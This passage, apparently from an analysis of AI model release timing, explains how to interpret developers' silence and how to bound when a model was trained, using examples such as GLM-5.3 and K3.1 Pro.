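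A developer may also be silent because it lacks chips, is waiting for a safety review or an export licence, or has decided to sell access instead of releasing the weights, and each explanation needs separate evidence. A new model on the company's own service with no weights on Hugging Face shows that the developer is still making progress, but not whether it withheld the weights because of caution, regulation or commerce. Closed models can still appear on Arena or in API price lists, so an analyst should check those before concluding that a developer has gone quiet, though a model used only inside the company may leave no public sign.

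The date of a delayed release shows only that the developer had the ability by then, and it may have had it earlier. Counting from the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, for example, would make Zhipu look two weeks slower than it was. The earliest possible date is harder to find, but the model's knowledge sometimes helps. If the model reliably knows about events in August without looking them up, its developer can't have finished training it in July. That leaves a range of dates, and for K3.1 Pro even a two-month range would be nearly as long as the 64-day lag Raschka measured.
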